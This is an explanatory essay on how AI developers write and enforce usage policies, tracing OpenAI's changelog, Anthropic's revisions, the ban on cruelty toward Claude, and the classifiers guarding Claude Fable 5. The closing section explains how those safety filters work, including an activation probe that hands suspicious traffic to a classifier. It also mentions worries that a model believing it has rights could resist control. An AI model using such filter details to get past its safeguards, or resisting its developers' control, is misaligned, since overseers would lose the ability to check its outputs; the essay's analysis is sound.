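# AI developers' usage policies and account bans as private rulemaking

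## What usage policies are and what they forbid

A usage policy is a list of things that people may not do with an AI model. The developer, the company that trains the model and sets the terms of access, writes the list, watches for breaches and punishes them, most visibly by closing accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish usage policies. Other developers call theirs an acceptable-use policy, a prohibited-use policy or community guidelines. The rules forbid activities ranging from bomb-making to cheating at school, and some mainly protect the developer's commercial position.

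Libraries, schools, employers and social networks had rules of this kind long before AI models went on sale. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that those older rules dealt with what a user put into a system, while the rules for AI models deal mostly with what the system produces. A foundation model, the large general-purpose model behind a chatbot, can in principle produce almost any content, so its developer has to consider almost any misuse.

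### The chain of contracts

A usage policy gets its legal force from the terms of service, the contract that covers payment, liability, disputes and termination. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses ChatGPT as a private person agrees, by using it, to follow the usage policies. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate version. Users don't negotiate the terms. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, and all other changes take effect when the company posts them.

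Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) work in much the same way but also bring in a supported-regions policy, which lists the countries and regions where Anthropic offers its products. A person can therefore break the rules by being in an unsupported region, whatever they ask the model to do. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the rule to organisations more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, even if the organisations themselves operate elsewhere.

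Businesses sign a different contract. Many buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model, and build products for their own customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, both the business and its users must follow the usage policy and the supported-regions policy. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the business's access. If a third party sues Anthropic over the breach, the business must defend the claim and pay any judgment. The business must also answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the model.

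The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, had a similar structure. The customer was responsible for everything its end users did. If an end user broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the customer to close that person's account, and could close it itself if the customer was slow to do so. The contract also gave third parties no rights, so an end user could lose an account under an agreement they had never signed and could not invoke.

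The chain can get long. On a page for its customers, the software firm Knack (2026) lists nine outside documents for its AI support feature alone, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Intercom. Probably few people who type a question into a support window have read them.

The published policy is also only the default. Under OpenAI's business contract, the order form that a customer signs takes precedence over the company's policies, so a negotiated clause can override a public rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, lets the company grant chosen partners exceptions case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers. Outsiders mostly cannot see these arrangements, and Klyman warned that a regulator who reads only the public text may misjudge what a developer permits.

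### What a developer can do to a user

Developers have a range of responses to a forbidden use. From mildest to most severe:

1. Refusal: the model declines to answer. The account stays as it was.
2. Filtered output: separate software, called an output filter, blocks, changes or reroutes the answer. Anthropic tells users that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".
3. Warning: the developer tells the user that it suspects a breach.
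4. Throttling: the developer limits how many requests the account can make.
5. Suspension: the developer closes the account for a time.
6. Ban: the developer closes the account for good, unless the user wins an appeal.
7. Referral: the developer reports the user to the police without having been asked.

Developers don't have to try lighter penalties before banning a user. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company suspend or terminate access without notice if it believes that a user has broken them, and a subscriber who loses an account that way gets no refund. Its usage policy sets a lower threshold, allowing Anthropic to act if it suspects that someone may have violated the policy. OpenAI's consumer terms require the company to "determine" that there was a breach, a legal duty to cut the user off, or a risk of harm. Both developers offer an appeal, which they handle themselves.

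Business customers get somewhat more procedural protection than consumers. Anthropic must normally give a business 30 days' notice before ending the contract for a material breach, and the business can use that time to fix the breach. Anthropic can suspend access immediately, but it promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. OpenAI makes similar promises and adds that it will try to keep a suspension narrow in a security emergency. Neither company's consumer terms include equivalent protections.

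Referral differs from the other sanctions because the developer does not control the consequences. Both companies commit in advance to reporting sexual abuse of children. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic reports to the "relevant authorities". For everything else, Anthropic reserves the right in its consumer terms to pass a user's inputs and outputs to law enforcement at its "sole discretion".

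### Rules for users and rules for models

Developers also write documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Klyman calls these model behaviour policies and distinguishes them from usage policies, which govern users' conduct rather than the model's. A user who breaks a usage policy has breached a contract and may lose their account. When a model departs from its behaviour policy, the developer has a training problem, whether or not a user did anything wrong.

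Usage policies overlap with the documents that describe how a model should behave, since a developer can enforce a usage policy by training the model to refuse what the policy forbids. But some rules for the model don't apply to users. Many developers train their models to be polite, yet a user who gets one to write a rude limerick has broken no rule. A usage policy can also cover conduct that the model cannot detect. For example, a student who asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War may want to study it or to hand it in, and the model cannot tell which from the request.

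A model card, the fact sheet a developer publishes with a new model, is even less binding. It often lists "out-of-scope" uses, but contracts seldom refer to it, so a user who ignores the list usually hasn't broken any agreement.

### The first map of the field

In 2024 Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, compared the policies of 30 developers. He started from an existing list of foundation model developers and looked for binding restrictions in each one's terms of service. If he found none, he checked the licence for its main model, then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Eighteen developers kept their main model on their own servers, and the other 12 released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

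He then read every policy line by line and listed each distinct use it prohibited, which gave him 127 categories. On a second pass he marked whether each developer's policy explicitly mentioned each use in nearly identical wording. The result is a grid of ones and zeros with 30 columns and 127 rows.

The most common subjects were misinformation or disinformation (26 of the 30 policies) and harassment or abuse (also 26). Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4). Some rules were unique to one developer. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, for example, forbade automatic posting of its model's text to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Baidu and DeepSeek, both Chinese, banned content "subverting state power", wording that Klyman traced to Chinese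 regulatory guidance.

Klyman found that more developers named misinformation than named child abuse material, and took this as a sign that some of them respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That inference is shaky because all 30 policies also ban illegal content in general, which covers child abuse material whether or not the developer names it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to forbid it has to name it.

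Anthropic's policy had 69 of the 127 restrictions, Cohere's and OpenAI's had 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had only 6. These figures measure how detailed a policy is, and Klyman cautions that a policy's strength does not depend only on its length. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for other developers. Klyman offers several explanations: many of them reuse a standard licence with a long list of restrictions, those with no policy were left out of the sample, and developers who cannot enforce a ban may lose little by including it.

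Klyman measures similarity as the share of the 127 categories on which two policies agree, and he counts a restriction missing from both as agreement. Short policies therefore look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute (6 restrictions) and Together, an American firm (7), would agree on at least 114 categories, or 90%, even if they had no restriction in common. The differences among longer policies are more informative. Amazon's cloud service sold models from Anthropic and several other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of theirs on fewer than 60% of the categories. A reseller in that position would have to enforce several quite different policies at once, and he found little evidence that resellers had built the means to do so.

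Developers disclosed very little about enforcement. A shorter post by Klyman, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reported figures from a 2023 Stanford study of ten leading developers. All ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Some developers have since become more open. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, reports how many accounts the company has banned.

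The survey covers policies as of April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs since, and both policies now include several subjects that were rare in 2024. Anthropic's current text took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on the tracking site ConductAtlas.

| Subject | Policies naming it in 2024, of 30 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
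|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 9 | No campaigning, lobbying or election interference | No deceptive or disruptive uses |
| Medical advice | 8 | Tools giving tailored advice need a licensed professional involved | A qualified person must review it, and the patient must know that AI was used |
| Weapons | 7 | No development, procurement or use | No design, production, testing or operation |
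| Plagiarism | 4 | No academic dishonesty | No AI-assisted work submitted without permission or attribution |
| Eating disorders | 4 | No promotion or facilitation | No promotion or facilitation |

In 2024 neither company's usage policy mentioned eating disorders. Both explicitly banned political uses at the time of the survey, but their rules have since diverged. In 2025 Anthropic replaced its blanket prohibition with narrower rules against deception and disruption, as Neowin reported in *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

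The entries on medical advice are conditions rather than bans, which a grid of ones and zeros represents poorly. Anthropic now applies its conditions in eleven areas, including credit, housing and employment. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* confined them to consumer-facing uses, but the 2026 version also covers an employer who ranks job applicants with Claude.

### Three sorts of restriction

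By subject, then, the restrictions are a jumble. They become easier to judge when sorted by their relation to the law.

Many prohibitions restate criminal law. Anthropic's users, for example, may not "Illegally produce, acquire, sell, or distribute controlled or regulated substances". Klyman classed more than 40 of his 127 categories as potentially illegal uses. Such a clause adds a second enforcer with a lower standard of proof, since Anthropic needs only a suspicion where a prosecutor has to convince a court. The developer's definition of an offence can also be broader than the legal one. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child regardless of local law, and its ban on sexualising minors extends to fiction and role-play.

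Other restrictions forbid what the law allows. Anthropic's users may not "Engage in erotic chats", which are legal for adults in most democracies. Anthropic also bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its own models, and OpenAI bans real-money gambling even where gambling is legal. A licensed arms manufacturer could break both companies' weapons rules through its ordinary work. With these restrictions, developers are making their own policy. Reasonable people disagree about most of these subjects, and the developers disagree with one another.

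The remaining restrictions protect the developer's business. OpenAI's consumers may not "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic forbids its business customers to build competing products. In Klyman's sample, 22 of 30 developers had clauses of this type, while only seven mentioned weapons. Six of the 22 banned training other models on their model's output, and the other 16 banned building a competing service.

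Developers sometimes give non-commercial reasons for these clauses. OpenAI now argues that a model trained on its outputs can pick up its models' capabilities without their safeguards. The concern is real, but the rule fits it poorly, because it forbids such training for models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own, and a model can be dangerous without being a substitute for ChatGPT. Anthropic similarly defends its ownership rule both as a matter of democratic interests and as a way to stop rivals from using Claude to catch up.

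### Why scholars speak of private governance

Formally, all of this is contract law, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Scholars nonetheless speak of private governance, in which a private body rather than a state makes and enforces rules of conduct, because the contracts serve functions usually associated with public authority. They set general rules for hundreds of millions of people, often to protect third parties outside the contract, and one company writes the rules, looks for breaches, imposes the penalty and hears the appeal. Klyman calls this self-regulation, but the term fits only partly, since most of the conduct being regulated is the users'. States have also begun to build on the arrangement. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce any, whereas China's 2023 rules require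 providers to warn users who break the law, limit their access to functions or cut off their service.

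## How the rules are written and revised: OpenAI's usage policies, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI keeps a dated changelog of revisions since February 2021 at the bottom of its usage policies. It has 14 entries, most of them a sentence or two long. Nine predate ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and five came after. OpenAI seldom gives reasons in the changelog, but the entries show a change of method. The company first approved products before their release, then switched to monitoring and punishment, and in 2026 extended the approval requirement to several kinds of customer.

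### Permission in advance

In early 2021 OpenAI's rules were called "Use case guidelines". A use case is the purpose of a product, such as customer service or drafting advertisements. Before releasing a product that ran on OpenAI's models, a business had to submit it for review and wait for an answer. Judging by the early entries, OpenAI sorted products into those it almost always approved, those it judged case by case and those it disallowed.

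The oldest entry, dated February 26, 2021, reads "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". By ruling out a whole type of product, OpenAI avoided deciding whether a particular tweet was spam. The current policy instead forbids spam, deceit and impersonation in any product, which covers someone running a thousand fake accounts. It has no rule against writing tweets, so a café owner may draft honest posts with ChatGPT.

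OpenAI reorganised its review of applications and then loosened it in steps. In November 2021 it added guidelines on content and renamed the document "Usage guidelines". In March 2022 it rearranged the rules around what it called "App Review", and in June it set requirements for each category of application. From October 25, 2022, businesses could release products as soon as they had submitted them, provided they complied with the policies. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped asking businesses to register their applications and said it would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations".

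The changelog does not explain this step, but volume is a likely reason. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and a person who asks a chatbot about a recipe has no application to submit.

### Punishment afterwards

A business that OpenAI turned down in 2021 lost time and perhaps a good idea, but it learned of the decision before it had customers. In 2023 the same business could start without asking for approval, but if it read the policy differently from OpenAI, it might find out only when it lost its account, with customers already depending on the product.

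The shift from reviewing applications to monitoring use also changed what OpenAI can see. A reviewer saw only what an applicant described, and an applicant could describe one product and run another. Monitoring can detect what people actually do, including uses they would not disclose, but it requires OpenAI to inspect its users' traffic. Users also depend more on the written rules. In 2021 a business unsure whether its product was allowed could submit it and get an answer, while a user with the same doubt today has little besides the text.

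OpenAI has reorganised its usage policies several times. On February 15, 2023 it merged its rules on use cases and its rules on content into a single set, with more detail on industries it considered high-risk. On January 10, 2024 it rewrote the policies to make them clearer and to give "more service-specific guidance". A year later it clarified what the law prohibits. In October 2025 it moved to "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". A single list is easier to find and enforce, but the same wording now has to suit both a firm that sells software to hospitals and a person asking about a rash.

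### One clause in two versions: licensed advice

The version of OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on October 29, 2025, barred anyone from using its services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved.

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT, without involving a lawyer, whether her landlord may keep her deposit. ChatGPT provides the advice, but she is the one using the service. She has broken the policy on one reading, but on another the rule applies only to people who provide advice to someone else.

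Posts claiming that OpenAI had introduced a new ban went viral. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, published by Particle.news, reports that company executives said the models behaved as before and that ChatGPT could still give general medical and legal information. They presented the update as a consolidation of existing limits. Journalists who tested ChatGPT found that it still drafted legal documents. This showed what ChatGPT would do, but not whether the policy allowed the tenant to use it for tailored legal advice. Her contract is separate from the model's training, and the executives' assurance about general information did not extend to tailored advice.

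The wording in force since November 20, 2026 is clearer. OpenAI now forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of the licensed kind without a professional's appropriate involvement. A new sentence adds that users may not state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorisation. Applied to five people, the two versions give these results:

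| What the user does | October 2025 wording | November 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks ChatGPT about her own deposit | Unclear | Outside the clause |
| A start-up sells tenants a legal-advice bot with no lawyer involved | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A start-up sells the same bot, and a lawyer checks the answers | Allowed, if that is "appropriate" involvement | Allowed, on the same condition |
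| An unlicensed adviser has ChatGPT write legal advice and sends it to a client as his own | Forbidden | Outside the clause |
| A clinic's doctors supervise a bot that introduces itself as a licensed doctor | Allowed by this clause | Forbidden |

The new clause seems to have left out the unlicensed adviser unintentionally. It doesn't cover him because he gives his client advice rather than offering an AI tool. He may still be breaking the law on unlicensed practice, and OpenAI separately forbids illicit activities. The bot that poses as a doctor may already have violated the 2025 ban on deceit, but a specific rule leaves less room for dispute.

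Neither version defines "appropriate involvement", so it could mean that a lawyer reads every answer or that a lawyer approves a template once a year. Anthropic's rule on high-risk advice is more exact. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the output, have the authority to change it, and hold a licence where the law requires one. The rule does not cover general information or help in understanding advice that a professional has already given. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review.

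But Anthropic's rule is also ambiguous. *Updating our Usage Policy*, which introduced the requirements, defined the high-risk cases to include products built on Anthropic's API that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. The current text covers anyone who uses Claude "to provide a recommendation" in a listed area. None of the exclusions plainly covers a person who asks Claude to interpret her own test results, so she is about as unsure as the tenant was in 2025.

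State law is moving in the same direction. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, notes that OpenAI's 2025 clause resembles Anthropic's revision of that August, and discusses both alongside new state laws. One of these, California's Assembly Bill 3030, has regulated AI-generated messages to patients since January 2025. Following a usage policy doesn't guarantee compliance with such laws, and OpenAI warns users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

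### What changed in November 2026

OpenAI announced the current version on October 21, 2026. In a notice to users, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), it said it had clarified its limits on training rival models, its protections for young people and its requirements for high-stakes uses. It had also written its existing national-security principles into the policy, and it now required approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

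The 2026 policy in part extended the earlier rules rather than just clarifying them. The 2025 policy forbade automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in sensitive areas such as housing, insurance and migration. The 2026 policy covers "high-stakes actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. An insurer that lets a model reject claims without human review breaks both versions. But suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, fills in and files a visa application that no human has checked. The 2025 wording probably did not cover this, because filing a form is hardly a decision, but the 2026 wording requires a human to review the application first.

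The section on children also changed in substance. OpenAI added sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) by name, along with any other behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. But the wording of its statement on reporting became narrower. In 2025 the company said it reported apparent abuse material and "child endangerment" to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It now says it reports such material and "other child sexual abuse conduct". The old phrase better covers cases where a child is in physical danger but there is no sexual element. It is unknown whether OpenAI's practice changed with the wording.

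OpenAI did not name the licensed-advice clause in the notice or the changelog, so readers had to guess that "requirements for high-stakes uses" included it. Both documents also omitted a new general power to exempt chosen partners from the rules.

OpenAI's changelog does not record every edit to its usage policies. In a copy saved on October 3, 2025, OpenAI promised to hold people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. By November 7 the phrase had been corrected to "inappropriate use", with no entry in the changelog. This correction was harmless, but a user in a dispute over the exact words on a given day would need a saved copy.

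### Approval returns for some

Three groups now need OpenAI's advance permission. Model-access intermediaries must get its review and approval, though a business that only builds a model into its own application need not. Customers with national-security or intelligence purposes already needed approval in 2025, and OpenAI has since extended that rule to law enforcement. Partners also need permission to do anything the policy otherwise forbids.

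OpenAI decides case by case whether to grant such partners an exception. It considers who the partner is, what the partner proposes to do, which safeguards apply and what compliance commitments the partner makes. It may require written terms, and an exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI says it allows exceptions because some forbidden uses benefit society if the right safeguards are in place. Its only worked example is government work in security and policing.

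Exceptions under the 2026 policy resemble the 2021 review, but in 2021 every business needed approval to release a product, while an exception lets one organisation do what the published rules forbid everyone else to do. The policy does not disclose who holds exceptions, how many there are, how to apply, who decides, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. A competitor of an approved partner could not learn from the policy that it could have asked for the same terms.

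Anthropic's policy has had an exceptions clause since at least June 2024, and the current wording is identical. The clause is narrower than OpenAI's in that it covers only certain government customers. Anthropic also runs public programmes through which eligible people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

### Who drafts, who gets asked and who gets told

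OpenAI does not say in its policy, changelog or notices who drafts the rules or whom it consults. It says only that people keep finding new uses for its systems, and that it revises the rules to keep them from being overly restrictive or to protect users better. The November 2026 text spells "sexualisation" with an "s" and, a few lines later, "sexualizing" with a "z", which may mean that more than one person drafted it.

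Anthropic says somewhat more, attributing its 2025 revision to user feedback, changes in its products, regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities. It also says that it works with outside policymakers, subject-matter experts and civil society, but its announcement does not name them or describe their advice. In *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, Anthropic said that, "With some help from Claude", its own model, it had simplified parts of its consumer terms, including the provision on people who sign up with an employer's email address.

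OpenAI and Anthropic give about a month's notice of major revisions. OpenAI posted its October 2025 policy at least 26 days before it took effect and announced the 2026 version 30 days ahead. Anthropic gave 31 days' notice in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Express permissions in a customer's contract remain in force after a revision, but an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber is unlikely to have any.

OpenAI's policy links to a form that users can fill in to be notified of changes. Anthropic offers email notices of changes to its usage policy through its *Trust & Compliance Center*. Both companies keep earlier versions available for comparison. A month is enough time to change a product or look for another supplier, but neither company used it in these revisions to publish a draft and invite objections.

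### Anthropic's revision of August 2025

In the post announcing its 2025 revision, Anthropic gave reasons for each of the main changes, which OpenAI rarely does in its changelog. The first change concerned AI agents. Anthropic had released Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer, and it had described real misuse of Claude in a threat report that March. It therefore added a section prohibiting breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure, though security researchers could still look for weaknesses with the system owner's consent. A separate help article gave examples of forbidden uses of agents, but Anthropic said it did not replace the policy.

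In the post, Anthropic also explained why it was giving up its blanket ban on political content. It had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes. Users told the company that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. The narrower rules that replaced it also forbid targeting voters. Of the revisions described here, this is the clearest case of users changing a rule, although the only account of their complaints is Anthropic's.

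Anthropic's old clause on law enforcement had so many exceptions for back-office and analytical tools that people found it hard to tell what was allowed. The company rewrote it and said the substance stayed the same.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, still chose which of its changes to announce. In *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, The Verge compared the old and new policies and found a change to the weapons clause that the post did not highlight. The earlier clause referred generally to weapons, explosives and other systems designed to cause harm. The new one, to which few people would object, also named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Three months earlier, Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards with its Claude Opus 4 model, partly to keep it from helping with such weapons.

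### The ban on cruelty to models

Anthropic's next major revision, announced on October 8, 2026, tightened the rules on weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and hardware controlled by a model. Most of the attention went to a rule, in effect since November 12, that users may not "Engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". TechRadar noted in *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* that the rule appears in a section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, alongside rules on suicide, bullying and glorifying violence.

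Many laws prohibit cruelty to people and animals, but a statute that protects software from cruelty would be hard to find. Animal-welfare law is probably the closest parallel to Anthropic's clause. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, and exempts scientific procedures that other legislation permits. The word "needless" has a similar function in Anthropic's clause, since it makes the user's purpose part of the test.

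Anthropic describes the ban as very narrow. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company means it for "extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing or research do not count. These assurances appear in the announcement, but the binding clause has only the words "sustained and needless", and Anthropic decides whether a user's cruelty has a discernible purpose.

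Anthropic already had a way to enforce its ban on cruelty to Claude. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the company gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation. Claude is to use it only after refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed, and never when a user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic said the vast majority of users would never see this happen, but it has published no figures. Because the ban is now part of the usage policy, Anthropic can also apply its usual sanctions, up to the loss of the account.

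#### The criticism

Some of the press mocked the rule, as in the A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. The more serious complaint is that the rule treats a program like a person.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had argued against the premise in an essay a month before the announcement. "AIs are not conscious," he wrote. "They do not feel, experience, or suffer." He also considered the evidence circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though its status were uncertain. His larger worry was that people may be unable to control a powerful system that believes it may be conscious and has rights.

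According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026), Anthropic's defence is that there is no evidence Claude suffers, but that uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies precaution. Anthropic reported that in tests before the 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 showed a "robust and consistent aversion to harm" and something resembling distress under abuse, and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. The company also reported that the later Claude Opus 4.6, when asked directly, put the probability that it was conscious at 15 to 20%.

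Suleyman's point about circularity seriously weakens that last number as evidence, because a model's statements about itself depend on what its developer trained it to say. It weakens the case for precaution less, since that case requires only a small chance that Claude can be harmed and a way to avoid the harm with little burden. The burden on users is small if Anthropic keeps to its narrow reading. Suleyman's argument about control concerns how a developer trains its models, and a rule for users neither causes nor solves that problem unless such rules later influence the training.

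#### What the rule protects

Anthropic has left the purpose of the ban open. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), noted that the policy does not explicitly mention "model welfare", although the company used that phrase in 2025 when it let Claude end conversations. Others have proposed reasons that do not depend on consciousness. Jackson Stakeman, a general manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told AFP that these systems reflect at scale what people put into them, which he considered reason enough for the change. TechRadar reported a theory that Anthropic wants better training data. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) considers how cruelty might affect the user's habits, the people the user later talks to, and future models trained on records of how people treated earlier ones.

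Concern for the model fits the text better than concern for users or training data, provided that a good purpose can justify some harm, as it does in the law on animal experiments. If Anthropic mainly wanted to keep users from becoming coarser, it would have little reason to exempt dark fiction, in which people can rehearse cruelty at length. If it mainly wanted clean training data, it could filter out abusive conversations without banning anyone.

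The rule binds only people who use Anthropic's products. In late September 2026, days before the announcement, a project called the AI Torture Chamber drew public anger. Its software pushes language models into extreme negative states by injecting numbers into their internal layers, and records what they write. SmarterArticles describes a run in which a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." The model was running on somebody's MacBook, so there was no Anthropic account for the company to close.

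## Output filters as enforcement: Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a forbidden request as it arrives, with or without closing the account. It does this with an output filter, usually built around a classifier that sorts requests and answers into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic relied on classifiers more than ever when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It considered the underlying model too dangerous to offer to everyone without classifiers because of its hacking and biology capabilities. A small group of organisations that defend important software got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

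### From a clause to a block

Anthropic's ban on breaking into computers has an exception for security researchers who have the owner's consent. A human reviewer could ask for proof of that consent. A filter has only the conversation to go on, and it has to act while the user waits. Anthropic therefore had to restate the rule in terms of what people ask for. After the launch, Anthropic published the resulting categories for cybersecurity:

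| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a weakness | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

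Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether the defences hold. The policy's exception for consent seems to cover it, but the filter blocks it, so the automatic rule is stricter than the written one. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and criminal break-ins differ mainly in who does them and who authorised them, and it blocks both until it has better ways to check.

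The developer then has to turn the categories into examples a classifier can learn from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that for cybersecurity, the company collected exchanges that broke the rules, added variations resembling the attacks it considered most concerning, and kept adding new attacks from automated testing. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible.

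For biology, Anthropic first writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules for what to block and what to allow, and then produces training data from it. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how hard such rules are to write with the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The usage policy is far too general to settle whether a question about venom counts as medicine or toxicology, so the answer depends on these working documents.

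Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company uses both common types of classifier, prompted and fine-tuned. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose model given the rule as a written instruction, so a developer can change the rule by rewriting the instruction. A fine-tuned classifier has had extra training on labelled examples and needs more training when the rule changes. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm.

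Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. First, all traffic is screened by a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block the traffic.

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the system acts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's choice as a "safety margin". The company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

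The developer decides what a flag does. It can block the request, send it to a weaker model or queue the conversation for human review. A flag can also count against the account. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and warned users that they might lose access. Human reviewers usually examined the individual violations that could lead to a ban.

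### What happened to a blocked request

At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers redirected requests on three subjects to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. The subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic said in its launch post that the filter would catch most requests in biology and chemistry, because narrowing it first would have delayed the release. The company promised to tell users whenever the classifiers redirected a request.

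The system card listed a fourth subject that the launch post did not, the development of frontier AI models, and gave building large-scale training systems and designing AI chips as examples. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, so this filter directly enforced a clause of the contract. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 initially gave degraded answers to such requests. On June 11 Anthropic amended the system card to say that these requests too would go to an Opus model. The change matters because a user who sees a notice can rephrase the request or take it elsewhere, while a user who gets a degraded answer may think it is the best the model can do.

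By default, business customers who reach the model through the API receive only a refusal with a code for the category. If they want another model to answer instead, they have to set up the switch themselves.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules, which also apply to the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The app labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it. A user who tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning gets no substitute answer.

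Anthropic also charges some users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before Fable produces any output. It says these charges disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose those filters because they have its lowest false-positive rates, but it gives no figures. If the biology filter wrongly blocks a student's question, the student pays for both the blocked request and the Opus answer, minus a credit for part of the cost of switching.

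Anthropic's main figure at launch was that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This intervention rate counts attackers as well as people with innocent questions, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also varies widely between users, and a biologist might trigger the filter every day even if a novelist never does.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. It would flag 950 violations and 9,999 permitted requests, so about 9% of its 10,949 flags would be correct.

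In general, if *v* is the share of requests that break the rules, *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of lawful requests wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is:

*vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

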